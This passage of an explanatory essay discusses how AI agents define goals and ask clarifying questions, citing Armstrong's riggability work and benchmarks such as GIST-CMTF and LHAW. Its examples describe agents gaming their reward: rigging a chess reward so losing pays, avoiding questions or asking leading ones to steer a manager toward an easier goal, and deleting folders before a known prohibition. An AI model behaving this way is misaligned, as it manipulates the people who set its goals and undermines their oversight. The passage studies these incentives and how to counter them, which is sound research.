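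Preventing an agent from shifting the average isn't always enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it earns the reward if the other side wins. White's victory is still the goal half the time, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

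In a small simulation, the agent's reward was 10 for the banker's goal and 1 for the doctor's, minus 0.1 for each move. When both parents would have answered "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It stayed undecided and took the banker's money, which had an expected value of 4.9 by its own estimate but −0.1 under the correct goal. When only the mother would have answered "banker", the agent made a detour to hear an answer it could already predict.

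Armstrong and colleagues describe a remedy that in effect separates goal definition from planning in time. An agent can't affect a goal that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, but if it has to pursue whatever goal will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. They also suggest using the goal that people would have written if they had never switched the agent on, which works in theory but requires somebody to estimate that goal.

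The sealed envelope has a serious drawback, which they acknowledge. A learning process that people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable, so a company that wanted complete protection would have to give up correcting the goal while the agent works.

Using one model to ask the manager about the goal and another to plan doesn't by itself remove the incentive to ask leading questions. If the company rewards both models for completed tasks, the first still gains from asking a leading question. The company would have to reward that model for something else, such as whether the manager still agrees with the recorded goal after seeing the alternatives.

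Another of Armstrong's proposals is to compensate the agent for each change of goal. When its goal changes from u to v, its score becomes

v − (expected v) + (expected u)

If the manager switches from the hard goal to the easy one, the agent expects a value of 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.40 = 0.40, the same as without the switch, so it has no reason to encourage or resist the change. But it also has no reason to ask her anything. If it knows she will forbid deletion at noon, it has no reason to avoid deleting folders at eleven.

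### What planning contributes to the goal

The case against separation is strongest when it means defining goals completely before planning starts. Many gaps become visible only during the work, as most of those in HiL-Bench did. Requirements engineers don't expect to settle all the goals before other work begins. In van Lamsweerde's account, identifying goals and more detailed work inevitably intertwine, and some goals emerge late, when somebody asks the reason for a technical detail that everyone had taken for granted. Simon's architect likewise discovered requirements from a partial design, and Rittel and Webber argued that people can't formulate a wicked problem before working on solutions.

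People also need to know what is feasible before they choose a goal, or they may ask for something that no plan can achieve.

Even when a goal is possible, its chance of success matters. Suppose the manager values the hard goal at 10 and the easy one at 5. Given the agent's success rates, the hard goal has an expected value of 0.40 × 10 = 4 and the easy one 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. If she knew this, she might sensibly choose the easy goal. She therefore needs to know the success rates, even though they also give the agent a motive to steer her. A question that omits them isn't neutral, but including them lets the agent exaggerate the difficulty. One partial safeguard is to have another program estimate the rates. Another, which Krentsel and colleagues suggest, is to get the person's own judgement before revealing the agent's recommendation.

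A planner can also help people test a goal before anyone acts on it. Van Lamsweerde describes a 1989 method in which a planner finds a way to achieve the goal, then looks for ways the plan could lead to a forbidden condition. If it finds any, it helps the person change the available operations. If the forbidden condition is "the only copy of the footage is gone", the planner would quickly find delete(Video), and the manager could remove that action. Krentsel and colleagues similarly suggest constructing cases where two plausible readings of the requirements call for different behaviour, and asking people about them.

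Still, a complete goal at the start is better than one the agent completes later. In *LHAW*, agents that could ask questions generally did worse than the same agents given the full request from the beginning, except for GPT-5.2 on software repairs. It therefore makes sense for people to settle what they can beforehand, as long as they can reopen the goal later.

### Asking as a step in the plan

*GIST-CMTF* (Babu and Shukla, 2026) combines a separate stage for defining the goal with questions asked during the work. It builds on a filter that describes each of an agent's tools by its preconditions and effects, as in classical planning, and shows the model only the tool it needs next. The filter can't choose a tool without a goal. A request such as "take care of this email" could mean summarising, answering or deleting it, and if the system guesses the wrong meaning, the filter efficiently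 leads the agent to the wrong result.

The added goal stage lists candidate goals with a probability for each. In its simplest form, it treats the request as ambiguous if the likeliest goal has a low probability or is only slightly likelier than the next. The system then offers the model a single action, which is to ask the user. The action has the same form as any other:

```
clarify_goal
  needs  the goal is ambiguous
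  does   the goal is specified
```

A planner can therefore add a question to its plan just as it would add archive(Projects). The user's answer supplies the goal, and the filter then runs.

The experiment used seven models and 120 tasks involving email, calendars, files, contacts and permissions. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded.

| Design | All requests | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
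|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees all 32 tools | 53.5% | 71.4% | 30.0% |
| Goal stage that commits to the likeliest goal | 80.1% | 52.9% | 90.4% |
| Goal stage that checks for ambiguity (GIST-CMTF) | 97.0% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Correct goal supplied by the researchers | 99.5% | 99.3% | 100.0% |

On ambiguous requests, a separate goal stage that simply committed to its best guess did worse than a single agent with no goal stage. The single agent could ask a question when it noticed a problem, and did so in about half of those runs. With the ambiguity check, success rose from 52.9% to 97.5%. Both versions showed the model one tool at a time, so the benefit on these requests came from checking and asking.

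The single agent's poor overall result is weak evidence about goals, since it failed most often when the request was clear. Weaker models seem to have had trouble using 32 tools. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded in 25.8% of tasks as a single agent and 89.2% with GIST-CMTF. Claude Opus 4.8 improved only from 97.5% to 100%, and fell to 88.3% with the goal stage that didn't check. A strong model may therefore gain little from this separation.

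The check also led GIST-CMTF to ask needless questions on 16.8% of the clear requests. A probability threshold doesn't account for how much a wrong guess would matter, though Babu and Shukla describe a variant that requires more confidence before the agent sends, shares or deletes anything.

The test results probably overstate how well the system works. The researchers wrote the ambiguous requests with vague verbs such as "handle" and "take care of", which they also list among the signs of ambiguity that the system can use. The tools were simulated, and an answer always resolved the gap. The candidate goals also came from a fixed list, so the tests don't cover goals that nobody listed.

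### One agent or several

Few other experiments compare a separate clarification stage with a single agent, and the closest ones usually change something else as well. When Cheng and colleagues used separate models to plan and act, agents continued with far fewer impossible tasks, but the experiment didn't separate goal definition from planning. The small model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained to ask questions did as well as GPT-5 in the same role, but both wrote questions on another agent's behalf, so the result doesn't show whether that agent could have asked for itself. AssistanceZero performed better when it predicted the goal separately from choosing actions, but one network did both.

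A single agent can also separate the two kinds of doubt. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent report its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in its next action. With only one score, low confidence could mean that the request is vague or that a clear task is difficult, and the agent should ask the user a question only if the request is vague. An agent might also choose an arbitrary reading of the request and then report high confidence because the action suits that reading. On the shared drive, the agent can be certain that delete(Video) will free 70 GB but not know whether the manager would want that.

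In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues found that how often agents asked questions varied more between harnesses than between models, so a company might get more questions by changing the harness than by adding a second agent.

None of these experiments tests separation by authority. In most of them, a simulated user answers whatever the agent asks, and nobody has to approve a change to a recorded goal. The case for separation by authority rests mainly on the incentive argument and on the point that an agent has no standing to decide what other people should accept. Krentsel and colleagues expect more capable agents to fill common gaps by themselves but still need a person for rarer ones. Their example is whether deleted files should stay deleted after somebody restores a backup. An agent that understands deletion well may still not know which outcome the company wants.

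The drawback is the demand on people's attention, which Krentsel and colleagues expect to become the main bottleneck as software gets cheaper to write. They suggest that people delegate routine decisions and keep the consequential ones. But researchers have long observed in other automated systems that people who handle only the rare, hard cases lose the practice they need to handle them well. A manager who hasn't looked at the shared drive for a year may approve a change to its goal without understanding the change. If nobody suitable is available, Krentsel and colleagues would limit the agent to reversible actions.
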